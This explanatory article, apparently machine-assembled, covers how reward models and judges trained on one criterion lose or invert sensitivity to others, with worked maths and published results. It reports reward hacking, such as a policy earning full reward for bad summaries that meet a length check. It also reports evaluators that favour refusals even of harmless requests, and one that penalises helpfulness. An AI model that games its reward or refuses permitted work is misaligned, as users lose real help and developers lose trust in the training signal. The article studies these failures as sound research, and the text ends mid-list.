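# Training AI evaluators on one criterion at a time: whether they stop seeing the others, and whether models exploit it

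## How do AI evaluators learn what counts as good?

A large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, first learns to continue text. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant using judgments of its answers. This takes far more judgments than people could supply, so developers build a second model to do the judging. An *evaluator* is any model whose judgments of outputs are used to train a model or select outputs. The *policy* is the model being trained, which learns to produce outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

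An answer may be accurate but rude, or harmless only because it refuses to help. Each quality on which someone can judge an output is a *criterion*, and developers often train evaluators on one criterion at a time. An evaluator that has learned to score harmlessness might stop responding to accuracy, and a policy trained against it could then become less accurate without lowering its score. Whether this happens depends a good deal on where the scores come from.

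### From a preference pair to a score

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A is curt but correctly answers about four days, while Response B is warm and nicely laid out but wrongly answers two weeks. Someone labels A as better. The two responses and the label make up a *preference pair*, the usual data for training an evaluator.

The person comparing the responses is often a paid crowdworker. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and largely let the workers decide by intuition what "helpful" meant. The labels were noisy, and the researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses with dead links.

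A model can also supply the label. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an open training recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, created some of its response pairs by having a language model rewrite a prompt so that it drifted slightly off topic. A strong model then answered the rewritten prompt, and that answer became the "worse" response to the original.

A *reward model* turns such pairs into numbers. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that maps its internal representation of a prompt and response to a single score, $r$. They fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons, in which the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

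$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The *margin*, meaning the better response's score minus the worse one's, is 1.5. The probability is then σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the margin is −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, so it widens margins, and pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score is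 meaningful only relative to other scores.

Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs in a single pass over the data.

The loss doesn't record why A won. A is more accurate than B, but it is also shorter and colder, and a reward model could lower its loss on this pair by favouring any of these traits. Other pairs are needed to separate them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists this gap among the main failure modes of Bradley-Terry training: if a large share of the better responses in a data set are polite or detailed, the model may give those traits more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. Enough varied data should partly correct this. But if every label records only which response is more harmless, the labels carry no direct information about accuracy, however many there are.

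### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model is trained, humans are mostly no longer involved. Wang and colleagues have the policy write eight responses to each prompt and the reward model score them all. They then update the policy to make the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Bai and colleagues used roughly half a million prompts for this stage, most of them written by a language model.

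The standard objective also has a brake in it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The brake is there to keep the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate. In practice it can be very light. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and thought the term might be unnecessary, and Wang and colleagues dropped it altogether. The reward model's score then does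 nearly all the steering.

### Judges and rubrics

A *judge* is a language model that uses words to grade or compare outputs. In the simplest version, a developer prompts it to rate a response from 1 to 10, then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. In another version, the developer asks it whether the response is good and uses the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score.

A judge with no further instructions has to decide for itself what matters. A *rubric* settles that in advance with a written list of criteria, often weighted. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. In one of their set-ups the judge checks each item separately, $c_j = 1$ if the response satisfies it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share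 of items satisfied:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the rice question might give credit for stating the right number of days (essential), saying to cool the rice quickly (important), staying short (optional) and not promising that reheating makes old rice safe (pitfall). Response A satisfies everything except the advice on cooling, so it scores 2.2/2.9 ≈ 0.76. It loses no points for being cold because the rubric doesn't include warmth.

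A rubric's score is a stand-in for quality, however the criteria are combined. The rubric can miss requirements, though this weakness is at least visible. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge one generic list of criteria for every prompt, the trained policy did worse than with prompt-specific lists, which they attributed to requirements the generic list missed. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, which also leaves the judge some room to consider qualities the rubric doesn't list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant with negative weights for undesirable properties, where a response earns credit for each fault the judge does not find.

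Developers now train judges as well as prompt them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes a pipeline that doesn't use conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Instead, a "generative reward model" grades the outputs using rubric-guided data. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so one network learns to answer and to judge at the same time. Scalar reward models are still used (the NVIDIA recipe is only half a year older), so evidence about both kinds of evaluator matters.

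### The score hidden inside a DPO-trained model

Much of the evidence on training in stages comes from models not built as evaluators. Their developers used Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without first training a reward model.

The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

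$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The $Z$ term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the $Z$ term cancels. The remaining score, called the *implicit reward*, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. DPO puts this score into the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model.

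In the earlier rice pair, the reference model gives A a log-probability of −60 and B one of −55. After some training, these become −58 and −57. A has gained 2 and B has lost 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.2, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is about 0.51. The model ranks the pair correctly when used as an evaluator, even though it is still more likely to generate B.

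*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explicit reward model and an implicit one can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Given this similarity, if a second round of DPO on harmlessness shrinks the margins built up by a first round on helpfulness, it is reasonable to suspect that something similar would happen in an explicit reward model.

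This is only a suspicion, though, because a DPO result may overstate how fragile a dedicated reward model would be. The same researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models from six small language models and found that the implicit ones rely more on a response's particular wording. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but about as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that implicit reward models did consistently worse than explicit ones at sizes of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

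The gap between scoring and writing can also be much larger than in the rice example. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate any valid routes themselves. So a DPO-trained model that still ranks pairs well on a criterion may not write well on it. The usual DPO pipeline also never uses the implicit score to train another policy, so these experiments cannot show a policy exploiting it.

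### Why developers train on one criterion, or in stages

The simplest reason for training evaluators on one criterion at a time is that the data are collected that way. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons separately in their base set, because crowdworkers had opposite goals in the two tasks. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response, which then counted as the worse one in training. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, note that such differences in instructions and tasks are common across preference data sets.

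Requirements also change after release. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, lists new regulations, shifting cultural norms and newly discovered failures as reasons to correct a model already in service. *LifeAlign* (2025) likewise addresses the problem of adding new preferences while keeping the old ones. Developers sometimes add a new source of reward as well. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* described a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them).

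Cost is also a problem, and *Beyond Static Models* describes rerunning all of preference training for every correction as impractical. That is surely true for some developers, but Bai and colleagues added new comparisons to the old ones roughly every week and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data.

Policies, as opposed to evaluators, are also trained one domain at a time for an engineering reason. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but testing code is slow, so a batch that mixes the two has to wait for the slowest item. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their policy first on general preferences, then on instruction-following, maths and finally code, with settings to suit each. They argue that this kind of reinforcement learning rarely erases earlier gains. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the follow-up to their paper, reports that some drift remains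 and adds a further stage to rebalance the model.

### Three ways to arrange the training

*Single-criterion training* uses pairs that people or models labelled for only one quality. *Joint training* mixes pairs for several criteria in one run. *Sequential training* covers the criteria one after another, and each stage starts from the model produced by the previous stage.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared single-criterion training with joint training in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained three reward models from each of six small language models, one on helpfulness pairs, one on harmlessness pairs and one on both. They did this with three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all. In one example, which involved a request about an email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, as if the request were a breach of privacy, while the other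 two scored the informative answer higher. The joint models were trained on the two data sets combined, so they differed from the others in the amount of data as well as the mixture.

Bhandari and colleagues study sequential training, using DPO on two criteria in either order. Each stage takes the previous stage's result as its reference model, so they measure all margins against the original model to keep them comparable. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also compares joint with sequential training, but it trains the policy in stages, using a ready-made reward model and a program that checks answers. The two cases are easy to confuse in this literature, but losing a criterion is more serious in an evaluator, because it passes the loss on to every policy it trains.

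### The hypothesis

The worry about specialised evaluators is really a chain of three claims:

1. *Specialisation reduces sensitivity.* Training an evaluator on one criterion makes its verdicts depend less on the others.
2. *The loss persists into use.* The evaluator still has the defect when it scores a policy's outputs, and nothing else in the pipeline makes up for it.
3. *The policy exploits it.* Training against the evaluator raises the score while quality on the neglected criterion falls, a form of *reward hacking*.

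An evaluator trained on one criterion may not lose the ability to judge others, and even if it does, the model it is used to train may not exploit the gap. The evaluator starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, so training it on harmlessness might leave its ability to judge accuracy intact. A developer may also pair a narrow evaluator with a second one, or give a judge a rubric that names the missing criterion. Even when accuracy earns no points, the model being trained becomes less accurate only if training finds a kind of response that scores higher and is less accurate.

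Wang and colleagues trained a policy to follow precise instructions, using a reward from a program that checked only whether a response obeyed the stated constraint. If asked for a summary within 300 words, the policy could earn the full reward for a bad summary that was short enough. In early experiments, its results on human-preference tests fell. They fixed this for one set of models by adding a reward model's score to the reward whenever a response passed the check. Because the checker had never measured quality, this case shows that a policy can exploit an existing gap, but not whether specialised training creates one.

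## When is an evaluator blind to a criterion?

Two answers to the question about cooked rice might be identical except that one gives the right limit of about four days and the other gives two weeks. They differ only in accuracy, so an evaluator's verdict on the pair depends on how it treats accuracy. Over a large set of such pairs, an evaluator can fail in three ways.

*Blindness* means that the evaluator's verdicts do not depend on the criterion, so it picks the accurate answer about half the time. *Inversion* means that it picks the worse answer more than half the time. With a *shrunken margin*, it still ranks the pairs correctly, but the gap between the two scores has narrowed.

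An accuracy of 50% doesn't quite prove blindness. An evaluator that always preferred the accurate answer on medical prompts and the inaccurate one on cooking prompts would also get 50% on an even mix, so the margins on individual pairs or kinds of prompt are worth checking.

A smaller margin weakens the effect of training even when every verdict is still right. The standard training objective multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the margin and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a margin of 0.3 by less than 2.

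But raw margins need a common scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. If all margins shrink by the same factor, a developer can therefore undo the change by lowering $\beta$. A smaller margin on accuracy matters only if it has shrunk relative to the margins on other criteria.

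*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, avoids the problem of scale by using prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of a reward model's result depends on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

### Never learned, or never wanted

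None of these failures shows that training damaged the evaluator, because a small language model may never have learned to tell four days from two weeks. It would then score at chance both before and after training.

A low weight can also be deliberate. Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and brevity 0.3. A judge that follows it will prefer a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one, but it isn't blind to brevity. When two answers differ only in length, it should still choose the shorter one, by a small margin. A deliberately low weight and a shrunken margin can produce identical scores, so the only way to tell them apart is to know what weight the developer intended.

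A developer may even intend a weight of zero. For example, a developer who plans to add a second evaluator for helpfulness may want the harmlessness evaluator to ignore helpfulness. It is hard to think of a similar reason to want inversion on a criterion like accuracy.

### A scorer with two weights

A very small model shows how training on one criterion can leave another intact, erase it or reverse it. Let criterion A be harmlessness and criterion B helpfulness. For each pair of responses, $a$ is the difference in harmlessness and $b$ the difference in helpfulness. The scorer receives a reading $x$ of the harmlessness difference, which may be noisy, and gives the pair a score difference of

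$$m = w_A x + w_B b$$

It starts with $w_A = 0$ and $w_B = 0.5$, so it is sensitive only to helpfulness. A developer now trains it on labels for harmlessness. To keep the algebra short, let each label give the size of the difference $a$, and let training minimise the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(w_A x + w_B b - a)^2\right], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_B} = \mathbb{E}\left[b\,(w_A x + w_B b - a)\right]$$

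Suppose the reading is exact, so $x = a$, and the two responses in every new pair are equally helpful. Then $b$ is always 0, so the gradient on $w_B$ is also 0. Training raises the weight on harmlessness to 1 and leaves the weight on helpfulness at 0.5.

Linear models behave this way in general. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study models with more weights than the data can determine, where gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. They prove that learning a second task is guaranteed to preserve the first, whatever the labels, only if the directions in which the two tasks' data vary are either the same or at right angles. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass through both tasks.

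In a deeper network, training is more likely to disrupt a feature that the new data don't use. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers. Training leaves the lower layer unchanged in directions that the new data never cover, but changes the final layer, which every feature passes through. On ten image data sets, training the whole network averaged 2% higher accuracy on familiar data than training only the final layer, but 7% lower accuracy on shifted data.

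Suppose helpfulness now varies between the responses but is uncorrelated with harmlessness, and $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1. The terms that mix them average to zero, so the gradient on $w_B$ is just $w_B$. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the weight, which falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after ten steps and to less than 0.003 after fifty. Stopping early leaves a smaller margin, while longer training makes the scorer blind to helpfulness. Labels that record only harmlessness therefore drive the weight on helpfulness toward zero, as long as helpfulness varies in the data, because any weight on it makes the predictions of harmlessness worse.

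Inversion takes two more ingredients. Suppose the more harmless response is usually the less helpful one, as when it is a refusal, so that $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of −0.6. Suppose also that the scorer gets only a noisy reading of harmlessness, $x = a + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent and has a variance of 1. The reading then has a variance of 2. Setting both gradients to zero gives two equations:

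$$2w_A - 0.6\,w_B = 1, \qquad -0.6\,w_A + w_B = -0.6$$

The second gives $w_B = 0.6\,w_A - 0.6$. Substituting this into the first gives $1.64\,w_A = 0.64$, so $w_A \approx 0.39$ and $w_B \approx -0.37$. The scorer therefore penalizes helpfulness. If two responses are equally harmless and one is more helpful by one unit, it scores the more helpful one higher only about 17% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. Real labels usually record only which response is better, but if the differences are also normally distributed, the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models leads to weights in the same ratio.

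For a correlation $\rho$ and a noise variance $s^2$, the weight on helpfulness is

$$w_B = \frac{\rho\, s^2}{1 + s^2 - \rho^2}$$

With no noise, the weight is zero however strong the correlation, so a scorer that reads harmlessness exactly would be blind to helpfulness but would not penalize it. As the noise grows, the weight approaches $\rho$.

Statisticians call this effect residual confounding. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. The correlation fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat. Ice cream sales still helped predict deaths because they carried information about the temperature that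 the ratings had missed.

Unhelpfulness likewise carries information about harmlessness that the noisy measurement misses. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the leftover association grows steadily as the true cause is measured less accurately, provided the other variable is measured exactly.

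The weight of −0.37 gives the best linear prediction of harmlessness in these data, so more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise, without removing the weight. It becomes a fault when someone uses the scorer on responses where helpfulness matters, or where the correlation no longer holds.

### Pairs that differ in one criterion

The same correlation can make a test misleading. A scorer that measures harmlessness perfectly and gives helpfulness no weight will prefer the more helpful response only about 30% of the time on ordinary pairs, if the differences in the two criteria are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.6. The scorer is blind to helpfulness, but this result makes it look inverted. To avoid this, the test pairs need to differ only in helpfulness.

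Such pairs are hard to find, so researchers make them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute as the average change in its score when only that attribute changes. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, but it tends to change other things too.

One experiment added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a model rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The rewriter also corrected the typos. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel. The remedy is to rewrite the new version so that it begins with a vowel again, then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite, still free of typos, also scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in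 both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute being tested.

On real reward models, comparing responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Some of the apparent sensitivity to these qualities therefore came from the test data.

*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the better response in a single pair, changing only surface properties such as tone or formatting. It keeps the worse response fixed and records how far the margin moves and whether the verdict flips. With a good evaluator, these edits should barely change the margin. But a change on a criterion that ought to count should move it, so if someone puts a factual error into the better response and the margin stays the same, the evaluator is blind to that error.

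When rewriting isn't practical, a tester can measure several qualities in each response and fit weights to the evaluator's scores. Lamparth and colleagues define "linear reliance" this way, using the same kind of equations as the two-weight scorer. They stress that the result depends on the data as well as the reward model, so weights from one set of responses may not hold for another.

### Chance, a baseline and a control

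Chance is 50% when an evaluator compares two responses, but 25% when it picks the best of four, as in most of *RewardBench 2*. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only reward models scored 27.65% on a factuality test with four options, so they were close to blind to factuality. On refusing dangerous requests, which was tested with pairs, they scored 0.22%, which means they almost always chose the wrong response. Judges that grade several criteria at once need other measures.

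The two are hard to tell apart on a small test set. The factuality test has 475 prompts, so an evaluator guessing at random would usually score within about four percentage points of 25%.

A tester also needs to measure the evaluator before training, or they can't tell whether training made it blind to a criterion or it was blind already. A reward model's scores are meaningless at that point because its scoring layer is untrained. The tester can instead prompt the underlying language model to compare the same pairs or, in sequential training, test the model from the earlier stage.

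Bhandari and colleagues measure accuracy relative to the original model. They count the share of pairs on which the trained model favours the better response *more strongly than the original model did*. A score of 50% therefore means no net change from the original model, which may itself have ranked most of the pairs correctly. After training on harmlessness alone, the score for helpfulness was 38.1%, so the preference had moved in the wrong direction on about 62% of pairs. That is a real loss, but it is not evidence that the preference has inverted, because many of those pairs may still be in the right order.

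Averages can also mislead. In another of their runs, harmlessness training cut this figure for helpfulness from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average helpfulness margin almost doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23. A few pairs with very large gains can raise the average while many others get worse.

Finally, a jointly trained control shows whether specialisation is the cause. The control should start from the same model and use the same number of pairs and training steps, but train on both criteria. If it does just as badly, the cause is something else, perhaps model size or data quality. Tanwar and Atanasova's jointly trained models scored 27.18% on factuality, slightly below the helpfulness-only models, so the low factuality score is not evidence against training on helpfulness alone. A control should measure margins as well as verdicts, because even when the joint models ranked a pair correctly, their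 scores were closer to zero than those of the single-criterion models.

### When the prompts change

In Bai and colleagues' data, the harmlessness prompts are provocations and the helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests. Bhandari and colleagues found that the portions they used shared only 0.86% of their prompts. Testing an evaluator trained on harmlessness for helpfulness therefore changes both the criterion and the kind of prompt. If the evaluator does badly, it may have lost its sensitivity to helpfulness, or it may just be unreliable on ordinary requests after training on provocations.

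Their results suggest that the data matter a good deal. The drop to 38.1% came from this data set. When they trained on harmlessness with the same model and settings but used PKU-SafeRLHF, whose response pairs are labeled for both criteria, helpfulness ended at 51.4%, almost unchanged. Prompts may explain part of the difference, but the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF also gave a far stronger signal, and many of its pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer.

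To separate these explanations, a tester could measure harmlessness and helpfulness on both ordinary requests and provocations after harmlessness training. If helpfulness falls on both kinds of prompt but harmlessness does not, the evaluator has lost the helpfulness criterion. If both measures fall on ordinary requests but neither falls on provocations, the prompts are the more likely cause.

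## What does an evaluator trained on one criterion make of another?

Most of the evidence concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, because researchers have collected separate comparisons for each. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which they called preference models, on eleven mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture held 42,000 comparisons, so including more of one kind meant including fewer of the other.

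Models trained on only one of the two criteria did "significantly worse than chance" on the other. The paper gives these accuracies only in a graph. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both.

Each reward model had already trained on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which should have given it some general sense of which answers people prefer. Yet a single pass over 42,000 comparisons on one criterion was enough to make it tend to favor the answers that were worse on the other.

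A large reward model seems to need less data on the second criterion than a small one, but it still needs some. In a related experiment, the researchers kept all the data and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by ten. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. In the mixture experiment, the larger models' average accuracy rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme and was nearly flat in between.

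Bai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both kinds of data may first identify the kind of conversation, then score the response accordingly. Another of their experiments, which measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts, makes this plausible. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a random provocation lay further away than a random ordinary request about 85% of the time, even though they fitted the measure without any provocations. A reward model trained on only one kind of conversation doesn't need this information, because the same scoring rule always works.

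The conflict may also be specific to these two criteria. When the researchers mixed in comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on both tasks as models trained on either alone, though this doesn't show how a model trained only on summaries would judge helpfulness.

### Meta's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models, describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because Meta thought a single model might struggle with both. Meta tested each reward model on both kinds of comparison, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

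| Test comparisons | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model still picked the better response more often than not on the other's criterion. But the safety model was clearly weaker on helpfulness, and the gap widened on easy pairs. When Meta's annotators marked one response as "significantly better" for helpfulness, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the gap was much smaller, with the safety model right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

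The obvious explanation for the milder result is that neither model was trained on a single criterion. About a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which Meta found especially useful for comparing two safe responses. The helpfulness model's data included some of Meta's safety comparisons and a sample from public data sets. Those sets include Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, so the 71.0% may partly reflect direct training on harmlessness. This fits the steep curves of 2022, where a little data on the second criterion greatly improved a large model's accuracy on it. But Meta also used different data and started from chat models, so we can't tell from this comparison which change explains the milder result.

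The 62.8% on Meta's safety comparisons is also weaker evidence than it looks. The chosen response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of Meta's safety data. In the other 82%, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so annotators must often have chosen between them for reasons other than safety. A reward model could do fairly well on such pairs even if safety had little effect on its scores.

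Meta ran some outside reward models on the same tests. One of them, SteamSHP-XL, scored 66.8% on the helpfulness comparisons from 2022 and 34.2% on the harmlessness ones, so inversion occurred in a ready-made model too.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova give figures for what the 2022 paper showed only in a graph, and they used much smaller models and a wider set of tests. Their data was the public release of the same helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They started with three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and three of SmolLM2, a newer family whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters.

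Both groups of single-criterion models learned their own task, and about equally well. Depending on the starting model, models trained only on helpfulness scored 69% to 75% on held-out helpfulness comparisons, and those trained only on harmlessness scored 70% to 74% on held-out harmlessness comparisons.

Many of the further tests come from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people have checked. The table gives averages over the 18 models of each kind.

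| Test | Better response | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.22% | 95.78% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.67% | 99.00% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | Refusal | 11.51% | 98.67% |
| XSTest, safe requests that sound unsafe | Answer | 91.36% | 5.76% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | Stronger model's answer | 87.39% | 17.83% |
| LLMBar Natural | Answer that follows the instruction | 61.39% | 44.44% |
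| LLMBar Neighbor | Answer that follows the instruction | 23.47% | 74.25% |

The first row is the most extreme. The test has 100 dangerous requests, so the 18 helpfulness-only models gave 1,800 verdicts, of which four were right. Blind models would have got about 900 right. These models' verdicts depended almost completely on which response was the refusal, but they favored the other response. Reversing every verdict would therefore produce a nearly perfect evaluator for this test.

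The harmlessness-only models made the opposite mistake on ordinary requests. AlpacaEval Easy pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The harmlessness-only models chose Alpaca's answer 82% of the time.

These reward models have no meaningful scores from before training, but both groups started from the same six language models and went through the same training procedure. The two groups scored 0.22% and 95.78% on one test and 87.39% and 17.83% on another, so the difference must come from the training data.

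### A preference for refusing

Inverted verdicts alone don't show whether an evaluator has learned to prefer harm or to ignore it. On a dangerous request, the response that complies is more harmful, but it also does more of what the user asked, so a reward model that valued helpfulness and gave harm no weight would choose it every time. The 0.22% is therefore not evidence that the helpfulness-only models learned to prefer harm. Testing that would require pairs of equally helpful responses in which one is more harmful, and the refusal tests don't provide them. In both cases, a policy trained against the reward model would be rewarded for complying.

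The safe requests in XSTest come closer to isolating one criterion. They contain alarming words but ask for something innocent, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Neither the answer nor the refusal does any harm, so the two differ mainly in helpfulness. The harmlessness-only models chose the refusal 94% of the time. In terms of the earlier two-weight scorer, they seem to give helpfulness a negative weight rather than zero.

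Whether a request was dangerous had little effect on the verdicts of either the harmlessness-only or the helpfulness-only models. The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal on 98.7% of unsafe requests and 94.2% of safe ones, while the helpfulness-only models preferred it on 11.5% and 8.6%. The harmlessness-only models had learned to favour refusals, but it is doubtful that they had learned much about harm. Models this small can learn to separate safe from unsafe requests better than this, since those trained on both kinds of data preferred the refusal on 86% of unsafe requests and 36% of safe ones.

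The harmlessness prompts explain much of this. Bai and colleagues say that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on provocations. They would have preferred a response that explained why the request was harmful and perhaps even talked the user out of it. But because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response each time, the training data contained little information about what such a response looks like. If nearly every prompt is a provocation, a reward model can easily reduce its loss by favouring refusals.

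*RMB* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, describes the conflict similarly, with helpfulness favouring detailed answers and harmlessness favouring refusals. Among the strong reward models it tested, those that ranked high on one criterion tended to rank lower on the other. A lower rank is a much weaker finding than inversion.

The results are less clear where refusing isn't an option. On the four-option factuality test, the helpfulness-only models scored close to chance, and the harmlessness-only models did only slightly better, at 32.53%.

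Evaluators trained only on harmlessness averaged 47.51%, close to chance, on a mathematics test that pairs correct solutions written by people with faulty ones written by a language model. This average came from two opposite preferences rather than an inability to tell the solutions apart. The evaluators built on GPT-2 scored between 64% and 76%, mostly choosing the human solutions, while those built on SmolLM2 scored between 19% and 32%, mostly choosing the machine-written ones. GPT-2 is unlikely to be better at mathematics, so the two families were probably responding in opposite ways to some difference in style.

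### Better at following instructions?

The last row of the table seems to contradict the rest. On LLMBar Neighbor, which tests whether an evaluator can tell which response follows the user's instruction, the harmlessness-only models scored 74.25% and the helpfulness-only models 23.47%. The harmlessness-only models also scored higher on LLMBar's three other adversarial sets, with 64% to 65% compared to 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses.

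That would be real transfer: training on one criterion would have improved the evaluator on another. The construction of the test suggests a duller explanation. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built each Neighbor pair in four steps:

1. They took an instruction and searched the same data set for one that was similar but asked for something different.
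2. A fairly weak model, with 7 billion parameters, answered the original instruction. This became the better response.
3. The worse response was an existing answer to the *other* instruction, from a stronger source such as ChatGPT or a human writer.
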